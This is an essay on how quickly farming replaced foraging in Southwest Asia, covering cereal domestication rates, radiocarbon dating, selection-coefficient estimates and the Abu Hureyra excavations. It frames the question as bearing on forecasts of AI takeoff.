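# How abruptly farming replaced foraging: the archaeological record and its use in forecasts of AI takeoff

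## What counts as farming and how its speed is measured

Farming replaced foraging, the gathering, hunting and fishing of wild food, within roughly the last 10,000 years. Humans and their ancestors had lived entirely by foraging for a few million years before that. Writers on economic history often cite the change as a sudden jump in how fast humanity grew. Some people, including the economist Robin Hanson, also use it to judge how suddenly AI could change the world. Hanson models history as a few long periods of steady growth with quick transitions between them. Whether archaeology supports the claim that the change was sudden depends a good deal on what one counts as farming and which span of time one measures.

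### Childe's revolution

The phrase "Neolithic Revolution" comes from the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe ("Neolithic" means New Stone Age, the period of the first farmers). In *Man Makes Himself*, Childe (1936) described it as the first of three revolutions, followed by the rise of cities and the Industrial Revolution. Brami (2019), in *The Invention of Prehistory and the Rediscovery of Europe*, traces that scheme's revolutionary structure to Marxist philosophy.

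Childe used "revolution" to mean an economic change big enough to put an "upward kink in the population curve". The steps leading up to the kink could be slow, and Childe thought they had been in the neolithic revolution, which he called "not a catastrophe, but a process". Childe (1950) repeated this definition in *The Urban Revolution* and warned readers not to take the word to mean a sudden violent event.

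Childe's model was Britain, whose population curve runs almost straight until 1750 and then turns sharply upward. The upturn is real, but Childe exaggerates it by giving 6.5 million people in 1750 and 16.3 million in 1801. The 1801 census counted about 10.5 million people in Great Britain, so his later figure probably includes Ireland and his earlier one does not. Anyone who pieces together a population curve for prehistory also risks joining series that measure different things.

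For the Neolithic, Childe had no curve at all and argued that there must have been a bend in it. Foragers cannot increase the supply of wild game by working harder, whereas farmers can clear another field, and their children are useful early on for weeding and scaring birds. Childe put the usual density of foragers in aboriginal America at no more than a tenth of a person per square mile. Farmers in pre-Columbian North America reached almost two, and on some Pacific islands thirty or more. Childe also pointed out that the Neolithic skeletons from Europe were several hundred times as numerous as those from the whole Old Stone Age, though the period was less than a hundredth as long. (The comparison probably flatters the farmers, who often buried their dead in cemeteries beside their villages, where excavators find them.)

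Childe's claim about speed concerned how fast people multiplied once they farmed. Childe could say very little about how long they had taken to become farmers, because dates before 3000 BC were "just guesses" and radiocarbon dating did not yet exist. Childe acknowledged that this meant presenting the revolution as a single event, "because archaeology can only recognize the result". Much of the apparent suddenness in the 1936 version came from knowing what came before and after the change but having no way to measure the time between them.

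### One plant, four stages

Wheat shows why "when did farming begin?" has no single answer.

A ripe ear of wild wheat shatters into spikelets, small husked units that hold the grain. These drop to the ground and seed themselves. People can still harvest the wheat, for instance by cutting the ears slightly green, and foragers camped by the Sea of Galilee were harvesting wild cereals about 23,000 years ago. Harvesting wild plants counts as foraging, even when foragers also burn off scrub or protect the plants they like.

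Cultivation starts when people prepare ground and sow. In *Domestication as Innovation*, Fuller, Allaby and Stevens distinguish it from domestication, which is a change in the plant. The wheat in the first plots was still wild in form, and archaeologists call this stage predomestication cultivation. It is hard to detect because the crop looks like any other wild wheat. The usual clue is the seeds of weeds that thrive on disturbed soil. Fuller and colleagues think this stage may have lasted two thousand years or more before the most important change in the plants began.

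That change is the loss of shattering, which can happen when a mutation keeps the ripe ear in one piece. In the wild, a plant with this mutation is unlikely to leave descendants, because its seed stays on the stalk. In a field that people sow from the last harvest, the mutation can be an advantage, because the grain is still on the stalk when the harvesters arrive. If the mutants keep contributing more than their share of the grain saved for sowing, they come to dominate the crop, which then depends on people to sow it. People depend on the crop in a new way too. They now have to thresh it, which shattering had largely made unnecessary, and Fuller and colleagues describe this extra work as a trap that early cultivators fell into unintentionally.

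*Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, puts the earliest cereals that look domesticated at about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago. Domestication could be dated from the first tough ear or from the first harvest in which most ears were tough, and the two may be very far apart in time. Wild stands also contain a few tough ears, so a single tough fragment doesn't show that a cereal was domesticated. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that domestication is a property of a population, and that only a high proportion of tough ears shows it.

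Farming, in the sense of an economy that gets most of its food from domesticated plants and animals, comes later still and can't be identified from the wheat itself. Childe supposed that grain and milk began as supplements to game, fish and nuts. The archaeologist Marek Zvelebil later gave this idea numerical thresholds, and *Low-Level Food Production* (Smith 2001) reproduces them. When domesticated species make up less than 5% of the food remains at a site, farming is available but not yet replacing foraging. Between 5% and 50% it is replacing foraging, and above 50% people depend on it.

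The stages are a convenient simplification, and some species skipped one. Rye and oats probably began as weeds in other crops, as Spengler and colleagues note, so they were changing under human influence before anyone meant to grow them. Bogucki (1999), in *Early Agricultural Societies*, describes a version by the archaeologist David Harris that divides the sequence by the jumps in human labour at sowing, at systematic tillage and at the growing of domesticated varieties. In any version, timing the change from the first sowing to dependence gives a much longer duration than timing only the last part.

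### Could people stop halfway?

If a mixture of foraging and farming is unstable, societies should pass through it quickly, however fast or slowly the plants change. Smith describes some evidence for this, a count by the anthropologists Hunn and Williams of 200 societies from a large catalogue of recorded cultures. Very few got between 5% and 45% of their living from agriculture. *Mapping the Middle Ground between Foragers and Farmers* reports the archaeologist Peter Bellwood's stronger view that the transition is all or nothing, like Caesar crossing the Rubicon.

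Smith thinks the gap between hunter-gatherers and farmers comes largely from how scholars classify societies. They label those that fit neither group well as "complex" hunter-gatherers or "incipient" farmers, which leaves almost nothing in between. For example, one prominent study used the Hopewell societies of eastern North America (about 200 BC to AD 200) as a model of complex hunter-gatherers, although they grew maize and at least seven native seed crops, four of them domesticated.

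Smith's argument seems stronger. The catalogue covers societies from recent centuries, after farmers had taken most of the good land, so it would not include a mixed economy that lasted two thousand years and disappeared before then. The gap may still be evidence of how mixed economies fare beside full-time farmers, but it is poor evidence of how long the first mixed economies lasted.

### Four things to time, and how to date them

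There are at least four ways to measure the speed of the shift to farming: how quickly the crop changed, how quickly people's diet changed, how quickly farming spread from region to region, and how quickly the population grew. These speeds can differ. A village might grow wild wheat for centuries, switch its diet in two generations and have no population growth until much later.

Nearly all the dates come from radiocarbon dating. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. Half of what they hold then decays in about 5,700 years, so a laboratory can work out an age from what remains. The share of carbon-14 in the air has varied over time, so researchers have to correct the result against samples of known age, mainly tree rings. This correction, called calibration, shifts dates from the time of the first farmers by more than a thousand years. Older methods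 needed a fairly large sample, so laboratories often dated charcoal from the same layer as the seeds. That date can be wrong for a seed that a burrowing animal dragged into the layer. Since the 1980s, accelerator mass spectrometry, which counts carbon-14 atoms directly, has allowed laboratories to date samples of under five milligrams, so they can date a single seed. Bogucki notes that much of the case for early domestication in eastern North America depends on this method.

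The evidence for the crop comes from grain and chaff that fell into fires, where they can turn to charcoal and keep their shape. A smooth scar at the base of a wheat spikelet indicates that the ear shattered naturally, while a torn scar indicates that someone had to thresh it. Specialists count both kinds in each layer and track the share of torn scars over time. They also measure grains, though better soil can make grains larger too. When few such counts existed, the finds seemed to fit a rapid transition. *Human-Plant Coevolution*, a modelling study, describes how a richer record has since pointed to thousands of years of predomestication cultivation, and then perhaps thousands more for the new traits to take over. *When half is more than the whole*, a critical review of wheat domestication, points out that the researchers who coined "predomestication cultivation" meant a short phase, with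 domestication possible in 20 to 200 years. Many specialists now think wheat and barley changed slowly, but Spengler and colleagues still find no consensus on how long the early steps took.

Archaeologists can infer what people ate from isotopes in their bones. Maize and millet photosynthesize differently from wheat, rice and most temperate plants, and contain slightly more of the heavy isotope carbon-13. The bones of people who eat a lot of maize or millet also contain more of it. Nitrogen-15, a heavy isotope of nitrogen, increases with each step up a food chain, so it helps to distinguish people who lived mostly on plants from those who ate a lot of meat or fish. The method works best where the new crop differs chemically from the old diet, as maize did in Mexico. It works much less well for wheat, because wild and domesticated wheat leave the same isotopic traces in bone.

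Archaeologists measure how fast farming spread by mapping the earliest dates for crops and herds and seeing how they change with distance from where farming began. Ancient DNA helps show who spread it. If a region's first farmers descend mainly from its earlier foragers, local people took up the new crops, whereas ancestry from elsewhere means that newcomers brought them.

Population is the hardest of the four to measure because no counts exist. Researchers estimate it from evidence such as the number and size of settlements, the number of radiocarbon dates from each century, the ages of the dead in cemeteries, and the genetic variety in ancient and living people. Each of these can go up for reasons unrelated to births. For example, a century may have more radiocarbon dates only because more archaeologists were interested in it.

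### False jumps and false slopes

Gaps in the archaeological record can make a slow change look sudden. If foragers abandon a valley and people with domesticated wheat settle there 2,000 years later, an excavator will find a layer with no crops directly under a layer full of them. Farming also appears suddenly in the local record wherever it came from outside. Childe was struck by how abruptly farming hamlets appeared around the Fayum lake in Egypt, but he also knew that Africa had no wild sheep, so mixed farming was unlikely to have started there. The Fayum sites record the arrival of an economy that other people had developed elsewhere, and evidence from Egypt can't show how long that development took.

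Labels also make gradual change look abrupt. If crops rise from a tenth of the diet to nine tenths over 3,000 years, a researcher who has only the words "forager" and "farmer" must still choose a single date for the switch.

The opposite error, making a fast change look slow, gets less attention. If twenty villages each switch to farming within fifty years, but at different times across a millennium, their average shows a gradual thousand-year change that no village experienced. Imprecise dates have a similar effect. If each date may be wrong by 200 years in either direction, a switch that took one generation will look as though it took several centuries. Calibration sometimes makes this worse, because in some periods the carbon-14 in the air fell at such a rate that samples centuries apart give almost the same reading. A slow trend averaged over a region is therefore weaker evidence of slow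 change than a slow trend within one well-dated site.

### Years and ratios

Even with perfect dates, people could disagree about whether the change was fast, because that depends on the timescale they compare it with. A change that lasts 3,000 years spans about 120 generations, and nobody alive at the time would have had much sense of it, but it takes up only 1% of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. Bogucki describes the shift as very rapid compared with millions of years of foraging, but says that within the last ten thousand years its speed varied from place to place.

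The 1% figure is rather weak evidence of suddenness, because nearly everything in recorded history looks quick beside 300,000 years. A better test compares growth rates before and after the change. A convenient measure is the doubling time, the number of years a growing quantity takes to double. For slow, steady growth, the yearly rate is about 0.69 divided by the doubling time. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of foragers doubled every 10,000 years and the number of farmers every 1,000. Growth then speeds up tenfold, from about 0.007% a year to about 0.07%. If the transition takes 3,000 years, it lasts less than a third of the old doubling time and looks like a sharp bend on a chart of the very long run. Yet even at the faster rate, a village of 200 people would gain only three or four in a generation.

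A forecaster who uses the change in growth rate between foraging and farming as a precedent for AI takeoff needs to know the rates before and after the change. The rate for foragers is much harder to estimate because small, mobile groups leave so little behind to count.

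## Wheat and barley in Southwest Asia

Counts of charred ears suggest that wild wheat and barley took roughly two thousand years to become crops across Southwest Asia as a whole, although some specialists think the counts are misleading. Around 1990, before archaeologists had collected enough ears to check, field trials had suggested that the change could have happened within a human lifetime.

Wheat and barley grow wild in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of hills and plains that runs from Israel and Jordan through Syria and south-eastern Turkey to Iraq and Iran. Its western arm is the Levant. The region's first farmers grew barley and two kinds of wheat, einkorn and emmer. The argument about speed is mostly over how long these three took to stop shattering.

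### A prediction of 20 to 200 years

Some geneticists had suspected a fast change before anyone measured it. Daniel Zohary, for example, suggested that 20 years might be enough once the first tough-eared mutant had appeared. To estimate how fast the change could happen, the archaeobotanist Gordon Hillman and his colleague Stuart Davies grew wild-type einkorn, emmer and barley with simple methods, measured how much different harvesting practices favoured tough ears, and used the results in a model of the crop's genetics.

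One worry was that the first fields might not have contained any tough-eared mutants. In *Proporcions de domesticacio mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius* (1991), the Catalan version of their study, Hillman and Davies assume a mutation rate of one in a million per generation. The mutation is recessive, so a plant needs two copies before its ear stays whole, and in the wild such plants leave almost no offspring. A wild stand would hold one tough-eared plant for every two to four million others. At 200 spikelets to the square metre, one or two hectares of crop would be expected to contain one such plant. A family of five that grew a quarter of its calories would have sown between 0.3 and 3 hectares. Hillman and Davies concluded that most early plots would have produced a mutant within about five years, and that even a plot of a tenth of a hectare would have done so within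 ten or twenty.

Whether the mutant becomes more common then depends on how people harvest. If a family cuts its wheat with sickles when the ears are nearly ripe, the wild-type ears have already lost some spikelets, because they break up from the top down, and the jolt of the sickle shakes off more. The mutant's ear is still whole, so its grain makes up a slightly larger share of the harvest than of the field, and the seed the family saves carries this gain into the next crop.

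Several ordinary habits would stop this. If the family harvests while the ears are green, no spikelets have dropped yet, so it gathers both kinds of grain equally. If it beats the ears over a basket, the loose spikelets fall in and the tough ears stay on their stalks, which favours shattering. If it sows the same plot every year, the spikelets that fell before the harvest sprout there too, which is why Hillman and Davies thought that crops sometimes had to move to fresh ground. They called this unselective farming "non-domestication cultivation". It could go on until the farmers obtained domesticated seed from somebody else.

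With the right methods, however, tough ears took over completely within 200 years in the model, and perhaps within 20 to 30, even if no farmer intended it. Wild ears ripen unevenly, so one intact ripe ear would have gone unnoticed among thousands of green ears, which are also intact. Hillman and Davies guessed that farmers would notice the tough-eared mutants, and could start choosing them, once they made up 1 to 5% of the crop.

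If this was right and early farmers used the effective methods from the start, archaeologists could date the beginning of cultivation to a century or two before the oldest domesticated cereal.

### Checking the ears

The archaeobotanists Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox ran the first well-known test. *Early farmers took time to tame wheat* (Bower, 2006) reports that they examined 804 fragments of wheat ears from four ancient villages in south-eastern Turkey and northern Syria under a microscope and sorted them by the scars that shattering and threshing leave. The oldest village, first settled about 10,200 years ago, had no domesticated wheat. A village from 9,250 years ago had a little, and the share was larger at a site from 7,500 years ago and larger still at one from 6,500 years ago.

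Tanno and Willcox (2006), in *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, dated the first tough-eared wheat to about 9,500 years ago and found that shattering wheat was still common in cultivated fields 2,000 years later. Their ages look like uncalibrated radiocarbon years. If so, calibration would make the oldest village about 1,700 years older and the youngest about 900 years older, lengthening the whole sequence by about 800 years.

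The sample is only four villages in different places, so a late village that happened to change slowly would make the whole region look slow. Tanno and Willcox themselves suspected that some farmers kept tending and harvesting wild wheat while others grew the new kind. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the prediction. If tough ears can take over a field in a generation or two, shattering wheat should not be common two millennia after tough ears appear.

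### How weak is weak selection?

The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional advantage that one inherited form has over another in each generation. At *s* = 0.003, tough-eared plants leave 1,003 offspring for every 1,000 left by the same number of shattering plants.

Wheat and barley are annuals, so a generation is one year. They almost always fertilise themselves, so nearly every plant carries two identical copies of the gene, and recessive inheritance has little effect on the calculation. The ratio of tough to shattering plants therefore grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each year. To go from 1% tough to 99% tough, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so for small *s* the change takes about 9.2/*s* years.

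| Selection coefficient | Years from 1 in 100,000 to 1% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 9,200 |
| 0.003 | 2,300 | 3,100 |
| 0.005 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 0.046 | 150 | 200 |

A takeover in 200 years thus requires an advantage of nearly 5% a year, and one in 30 years requires more than 30%. Harvesting could plausibly produce advantages this large. If reapers lose a third of the grain from shattering ears and none from tough ones, the tough plants have a 50% advantage in the harvested seed.

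The middle column shows how long the mutants remain too rare for archaeologists to find. Under weak selection this period lasts for millennia, so the earliest tough ears found could date from a late stage of the process.

### Barley's path, and the wheats'

Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017), in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, estimated *s* from the archaeological counts. Earlier attempts had drawn one straight line through all the data, which gives a single average rate for a process that may have sped up and slowed down. Allaby and colleagues instead compared sites in pairs. For example, if tough ears make up 10% of the barley at one site and 30% at another that is 500 years younger, and the second crop descends from the first, *s* was about 0.0027 over that period. They estimated *s* for each pair by simulation, assuming that 98% of the plants fertilised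 themselves, and allowed for the uncertainty that comes from small samples.

It is hard to tell which crop descends from which. No known site was occupied for the whole process, so Allaby and colleagues linked sites into "selection chains". They scored every possible link by how fast people would have had to carry seed between the two sites and how strong selection would have had to be, and kept the links that needed the slowest travel and the weakest selection. This is a reasonable way to choose among many possible histories, but it favours low values of *s*.

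Barley has the best record. Nearly all of it was wild before 9500 BC. Between 9000 and 8500 BC, tough forms made up as much as 30% of the barley at a few sites, and after 7400 BC some sites had only tough forms. Estimates of *s* for barley are below 0.002 early in the ninth millennium BC and above 0.003 later in it, with values over 0.005 in the northern Levant. For einkorn, *s* rose from about 0.001 before 8250 BC to about 0.003 after 8000 BC. For emmer, it was about 0.001 in 8000 BC and may have exceeded 0.004 in the following millennium. However, there are only 672 identifiable fragments of emmer and 504 of einkorn across all sites and periods. Selection on Chinese rice was about as weak.

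A cruder calculation, without any chains, gives a similar answer for barley. Going from 30% tough in 8750 BC to 99% in 7400 BC takes an *s* of about 0.004. The early tough fragments may mean little, since roughly a tenth of the scars in modern wild barley are also rough. But even if the true share in 8750 BC was only 1%, *s* would be about 0.007, less than a sixth of what a 200-year takeover needs. The low values therefore do not seem to be an artefact of how Allaby and colleagues linked the sites.

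Allaby and colleagues' dates for the start of the process are much less reliable. They used the early selection coefficients to extrapolate back to when only one plant in 100,000 had tough ears. This gives about 10,500 BC for barley in the northern Levant and an average of about 20,000 BC for barley in the southern Levant. One einkorn site implies 30,000 BC, while later einkorn sites imply 14,000 to 10,000 BC. This spread suggests that small errors in the early counts produce large errors in the dates. If some of the early "tough" barley was ordinary wild barley, the southern date in particular could be thousands of years too old. Allaby and colleagues say that selection this early may have had nothing to do with cultivation, and that gathering from wild stands could have relaxed the pressure on plants to scatter their seed.

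### Why the fields lagged behind the experiment

Hillman and Davies measured the selection that a particular way of farming could produce, whereas the archaeological counts average over everything people did, across thousands of fields and in good and bad years. Selection at 0.046 in one year out of fifteen, and none in the others, averages about 0.003. Early farmers may well have harvested in the selective way only now and then. They may also have left fields fallow, so that the crop reseeded itself, or topped up their seed from wild stands after a poor harvest, either of which would have let wild-type plants back in.

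The timing of the speed-up fits the idea that farming practice mattered. Selection strengthened around 8000 BC, most in the northern Levant, where more elaborate sickles were coming into use. It did not strengthen over time in the southern Levant. Maeda, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Narrowing the harvest*, compared sickle finds from 12,000 to 5000 BC with plant remains from across the Fertile Crescent. They found that people in parts of the Levant invested more in sickles as cereal farming grew, but that sickles did not drive the first stages of domestication. So the sickles in Hillman and Davies's mechanism probably contributed more to completing domestication than to starting it.

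Allaby and colleagues also offer a genetic explanation. Harvesting was changing dozens of genes at once, and a population can withstand only so much selection in total, because selection works by preventing some plants from reproducing. The more genes are changing, the weaker the selection on each has to be. Their estimates of *s* are close to this model's predictions. The model doesn't explain why selection strengthened when it did, but a change in harvesting could.

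### The case for rapid domestication

The main dissenters are the plant scientist Shahal Abbo and the archaeologist Avi Gopher, with several colleagues. They think people who knew wild plants well picked out promising ones and domesticated them quickly and deliberately, in one small part of south-eastern Turkey. In *When half is more than the whole*, they and the plant scientist Zvi Peleg attack the practice of counting scars.

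Emmer has two sets of chromosomes, one from each of two ancestral grasses, and each set has its own copy of a gene that makes the ear shatter. The ear stays whole if both copies fail, but if only one fails, the top shatters and the bottom does not. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher examined such ears under an electron microscope and found smooth, wild-looking scars on the upper spikelets and rough, domesticated-looking ones on the lower, so a single plant can leave both kinds of evidence.

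These half-brittle ears also occur in nature. In twenty years of surveying wild emmer in Israel, the team never found a plant with a fully tough ear, but in April 2021, after a few days of unusual heat, they saw extensive stands of half-shattered ears on Mount Gilboa. A forager could have noticed plants like these and sown them on purpose. The share of rough scars in the harvest would then have depended on the weather and the date of reaping. Someone who reaped after the tops had fallen would have gathered mostly the tough lower halves. A village with 30% rough scars and a later village with 60% might therefore have grown the same unchanging stock of half-brittle emmer, with the later village harvesting it a fortnight later in the season.

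This is a serious problem for emmer. In the counts that Allaby and colleagues use, about 26% of the emmer in the southern Levant before 8300 BC already looks tough, which is roughly what a half-brittle stock might produce. It is less of a problem for barley, where the failure of a single gene is enough to make the whole ear tough, although *When half is more than the whole* notes that crosses between barley varieties can show intermediate degrees of brittleness. Weather and harvest dates also vary from year to year. This variation could easily make the counts noisy, but it is hard to see how it could take barley from almost no tough ears to only tough ears over two thousand years.

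Abbo and Gopher have another objection, which applies to every cereal. Archaeologists dig up what people burned in their villages, which may not match what grew in their fields. If villagers farmed fully domesticated wheat and also gathered wild wheat from the hills, their hearths would hold a mixture even if the crop had changed within decades. I think this is their best point, and the counts alone can't rule it out. But it would mean that people's habits changed slowly even if the plant changed fast, because villagers who already had a fully domesticated crop would have kept bringing wild cereals home for many centuries.

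Their preferred evidence comes from lentils and peas. Most wild legume seeds lie dormant after sowing, so a farmer who plants them gets very little back in the first year. Growing them would not have been worth the effort until someone found a mutant that sprouted at once, so domestication would have come before cultivation, without a long phase of growing wild plants. If legumes changed quickly, they argue, there is no reason to assume that cereals took millennia. The step from legumes to cereals seems weak to me because, although wild wheat and barley also have some dormancy, Hillman and Davies grew them as crops without any mutants. Archaeologists also can't check the legume argument against the finds, because a charred lentil looks the same whether or not it would have sprouted.

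Wheat does seem to have changed quickly at one site, Çayönü in south-eastern Turkey. *Genetic variation and genetic control of intraspikelet differences in grain weight* reports that the lowest layers with emmer there contain only slender, wild-type grains, while the upper half of the early deposits contains only plump, domesticated-type grains. The early deposits cover about 500 radiocarbon years. The villagers may have bred the new wheat themselves or obtained it from neighbours. Either way, a switch within a few centuries at one village is compatible with a much slower change across the region.

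Fuller, Willcox and Allaby (2012), in *Early agricultural pathways*, had already answered an earlier version of the single-origin argument. They pointed out that nobody had tested the core-area idea directly against archaeological evidence. When they compared the dates of sites, they found domestication under way earlier outside the supposed core than inside it. They also found false starts and dead ends, with people cultivating more species than the eight crops that the single-origin account usually covers. These findings are a good argument against one group inventing the whole package, but weaker evidence about how long any particular plant took to change.

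Genetic studies have not settled where barley was domesticated. *Episodes of gene flow and selection during the evolutionary history* (2021) compared 310 wild, cultivated and feral or hybrid barleys and traced the cultivated ones to a single founding population in the western Fertile Crescent, with later mixing from wild plants. *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* (2025) favours several centres, followed by a long period of cultivation, and finds that the lineage leading to the crop began to diverge about 25,000 years ago. It interprets this as a drawn-out "proto-domestication", but wild populations can also diverge without anyone harvesting them, particularly during an ice age. The number of origins does not determine how fast barley was domesticated, since the change could have been slow or quick in either case.

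### Reaping before farming

People were certainly harvesting these plants long before they domesticated them. The earliest good evidence is from Ohalo II, a 23,000-year-old camp by the Sea of Galilee. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* (Snir, Nadel and colleagues, 2015) argues that the camp's inhabitants were already cultivating cereals on a small scale, and that some of the other plants there were forerunners of field weeds. It also describes a flint blade with the kind of polish left by cutting cereal stems as they turn from green to yellow.

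It is one of five such blades in a collection of around 100,000 stone artefacts from Ohalo II. *Composite sickles and cereal harvesting methods* (Groman-Yaroslavski et al., 2016) reports that people held some of the blades in the hand, set others into handles, and used none of them very much. This small number of blades and their light wear do not suggest that the community depended on harvesting cereals. If the people of Ohalo II did sow, it does not seem to have led to later farming. Allaby and colleagues treat the site as a probable dead end, unconnected to the later crops, and farming villages appeared in the region only about 12,000 years afterwards.

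The next people to leave sickles in any number were the Natufians, foragers who lived in the Levant from about 15,000 to 12,000 years ago and in some places settled for much of the year. In August 2026 a team at the University of Haifa published a study of 158 Natufian sickle blades, 90 from el-Wad on Mount Carmel and 68 from Salibiya I in the Jordan Valley. The team made 22 replica sickles, cut wild cereals with them at different stages of ripeness, and compared the wear. The university's *The Natufians Developed a Sophisticated Harvesting Technique for Wild Cereals* reports that every ancient blade had wear consistent with harvesting cereals. At el-Wad about half the blades had cut half-ripe plants and half had cut riper ones, while at Salibiya I about 65% had cut the riper plants. The researchers infer that the harvest lasted several weeks.

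They also argue that the Natufians recognised and used non-shattering varieties, and that they sowed. They reason that cutting ears before they shatter leaves less seed on the ground, so people would have had to sow some of what they gathered to keep up their yields. This seems plausible, but the wear on a blade can only show what it cut and how ripe the plant was. Reapers also miss plenty of grain, and wild stands can recover from what is left. People who followed the ripening from one hillside to the next would produce the same mixture of wear without sowing.

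In *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*, Abdo, Palomo Pérez and colleagues (2026) scanned twelve Natufian blades. Five had mostly cut wild cereals, one had cut reeds or grasses, and six had cut a mixture. The five cereal blades had each been used for about 13 to 25 hours. Sickle blades make up only about 1% of the retouched tools at Jeftelik, and no more than about 4% at any of the other Natufian sites they list. Abdo and colleagues think that cereals mattered to the Natufians, but that people mostly plucked the ears, uprooted the plants or beat out the grain, and used sickles when a heavy crop had to be harvested quickly.

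They also say there is no indication that anyone cultivated cereals in this period. But their own experiment could not have found any, because they assumed the Natufians had no cultivated cereals and left them out of the reference collection. The evidence against Natufian cultivation comes from other work, including earlier studies that matched sickle polish to natural stands.

Who is right may not matter much for the speed of domestication. Cutting half-ripe ears gives plants with tough, non-shattering ears little advantage. Reaping a wild stand without resowing gives them none, because people eat the tough ears while the shattering ones seed the ground. People could have reaped wild stands this way for thousands of years without changing the plants.

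### When did cultivation start?

Working out how long domestication took requires a date for the start of cultivation as well as a date for the first domesticated crop. Archaeologists have inferred cultivation at more than a dozen sites in the Fertile Crescent from 9700 to 8700 BC, when nearly all the cereals were still wild. They have relied heavily on the seeds of field weeds and on unusually large grains, but both kinds of evidence now look weaker than they did.

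Weeds are ambiguous evidence of cultivation because many of the supposed field weeds also grow among wild cereals. The archaeobotanist Alexander Weide and colleagues compared weeds from modern tilled fields and modern wild stands to find traits that distinguish them. One was the length of the flowering season, since plants that flower for many months recover better from tillage. In 2022, they applied the test to early sites and found that the weeds did not fit regular yearly tillage.

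Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, used the same test at Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two early villages 25 kilometres apart in southern Jordan. Eight of the nine usable samples resembled untilled wild stands. The ninth was borderline and probably a mixture from several sources. The sample is small, and a test for tillage cannot detect sowing on unbroken ground. Whitlam and colleagues accept that the villagers may have resown from time to time and kept grazing animals away, and they want to redefine predomestication cultivation to include such practices.

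Their results on grain size are more surprising. Experiments had already cast doubt on the usual explanation for large grains, which is that tilling buried seeds more deeply and bigger seeds were more likely to reach the surface. *Genetic evidence for differential selection of grain and embryo weight* (2015) notes that wild and domesticated wheat seedlings emerge about equally well from depths of up to seven centimetres. Whitlam and colleagues looked into a simpler explanation, that some plants had more water.

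They could test this because a plant that is short of water partly closes the pores in its leaves and takes up relatively more carbon-13, and the grain preserves the difference. They measured 228 barley grains and analysed the carbon in 143 grains of barley and wheat. At el-Hemmeh, the larger barley grains had generally grown in wetter conditions. Some were as big as domesticated barley even though they date from before 8700 BC, when the ears at the site were still wild. By about 7500 BC the ears there were mostly of the tough, domesticated kind, but the average breadth of the grains had increased only from 2.40 to 2.47 millimetres.

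Water accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in grain size at el-Hemmeh, and the barley at Sharara had smaller grains despite growing in wetter conditions, which Whitlam and colleagues attribute to a local wild strain. Grain size is partly inherited, and across the region it kept increasing after tough ears had become dominant. But a large grain from about 11,000 years ago may have come from a damp spot or a good year, so without tough ears or some other sign of sowing, it is poor evidence that anyone planted it.

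El-Hemmeh also shows how little we can learn from one village about the speed of domestication. People lived there until about 8700 BC and again from about 7500 BC, and the barley changed from wild to domesticated in between. If the share of barley with a tough rachis rose from 1% to 90% over those 1,200 years, the selection coefficient (*s*) would only need to be about 0.006, but a change that took 50 years would have left the same remains.

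The doubts about weeds and grain size also affect estimates of how long the transition took. If people before 9000 BC were mostly looking after wild stands, cultivation in the strict sense began later than many accounts assume. Barley that was up to 30% tough between 9000 and 8500 BC suggests that some people were resowing by then. The fully tough barley of about 7400 BC came roughly 1,100 to 1,600 years later. That interval is much shorter than the three or four thousand years that some specialists give for the whole process, but still at least five times as long as the slowest version of Hillman and Davies's prediction.

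## Abu Hureyra, a village that changed from hunting to herding

About 9,300 years ago the people of Abu Hureyra, a village on the Euphrates in northern Syria, stopped relying on gazelle for most of their meat and turned to sheep and goats. The change looks abrupt in the layers of the mound, but by then the villagers had been growing domesticated crops for more than a thousand years. The counts of wheat and barley ears come from many sites that each cover only part of the process, while Abu Hureyra had foragers and then farmers on the same spot over a span of more than 5,000 years.

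### Two villages in one mound

The archaeologist Andrew Moore excavated the site in 1972 and 1973, shortly before a new dam flooded it. His team dug seven trenches, some of them 100 metres apart, through up to eight metres of deposits. They also stirred large amounts of soil in water and skimmed off the charred plant remains, which researchers still study. Most of the mound consisted of the farmers' collapsed mudbrick houses. The foragers' village lay underneath, and the team reached it in only one trench, so all the evidence about the foragers comes from a small part of their settlement.

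The first radiocarbon dates left a misleading gap of 1,400 years between the two villages, as if foragers had abandoned the place and farmers had moved in long afterwards (Moore 1992, *The Impact of Accelerator Dating at the Early Village of Abu Hureyra*). Forty accelerator dates, mostly on scraps of grain and bone, cut the gap to about 300 radiocarbon years. The site may have been occupied even during that time. The farmers' building work removed the top of the older village, and Smith, Oechsner and colleagues (2022), in *Epipalaeolithic animal tending to Neolithic herding at Abu Hureyra*, list an intermediate occupation of which only traces survive.

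| Phase | Years ago | Settlement | Meat | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 13,300–12,800 | Huts over shallow pits | Mostly gazelle, with small game and a few wild sheep | Tree fruits, wild rye and einkorn, many others |
| 1B | 12,800–12,300 | Rectangular huts at ground level | Mostly gazelle; less small game, slightly more sheep and wild cattle | Fewer tree fruits, more small seeds from the steppe |
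| 1C | 12,300–11,400 | Huts | As in 1B, with still less small game | As in 1B |
| Intermediate | 11,400–10,600 | Little survives | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2A | 10,600–9,300 | Mudbrick houses, about 8 hectares | Gazelle still ahead of sheep and goats | Domesticated cereals and pulses, plus wild plants |
| 2B | 9,300–8,000 | About 16 hectares | Sheep and goats ahead of gazelle | Mostly crops |
| 2C | 8,000–7,800 | About 7 hectares | Sheep and goats, with more cattle and pigs | Crops more dominant still |

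### Did foragers grow rye?

The first villagers gathered more than 120 kinds of plant and probably lived at the site all year. Some of their bones have damage from long hours at a grinding stone, so people were processing a lot of seed before they farmed. About 12,800 years ago, the climate turned cold and dry for over a thousand years, a period called the Younger Dryas. Tree fruits and wild cereals became much scarcer among the plant remains.

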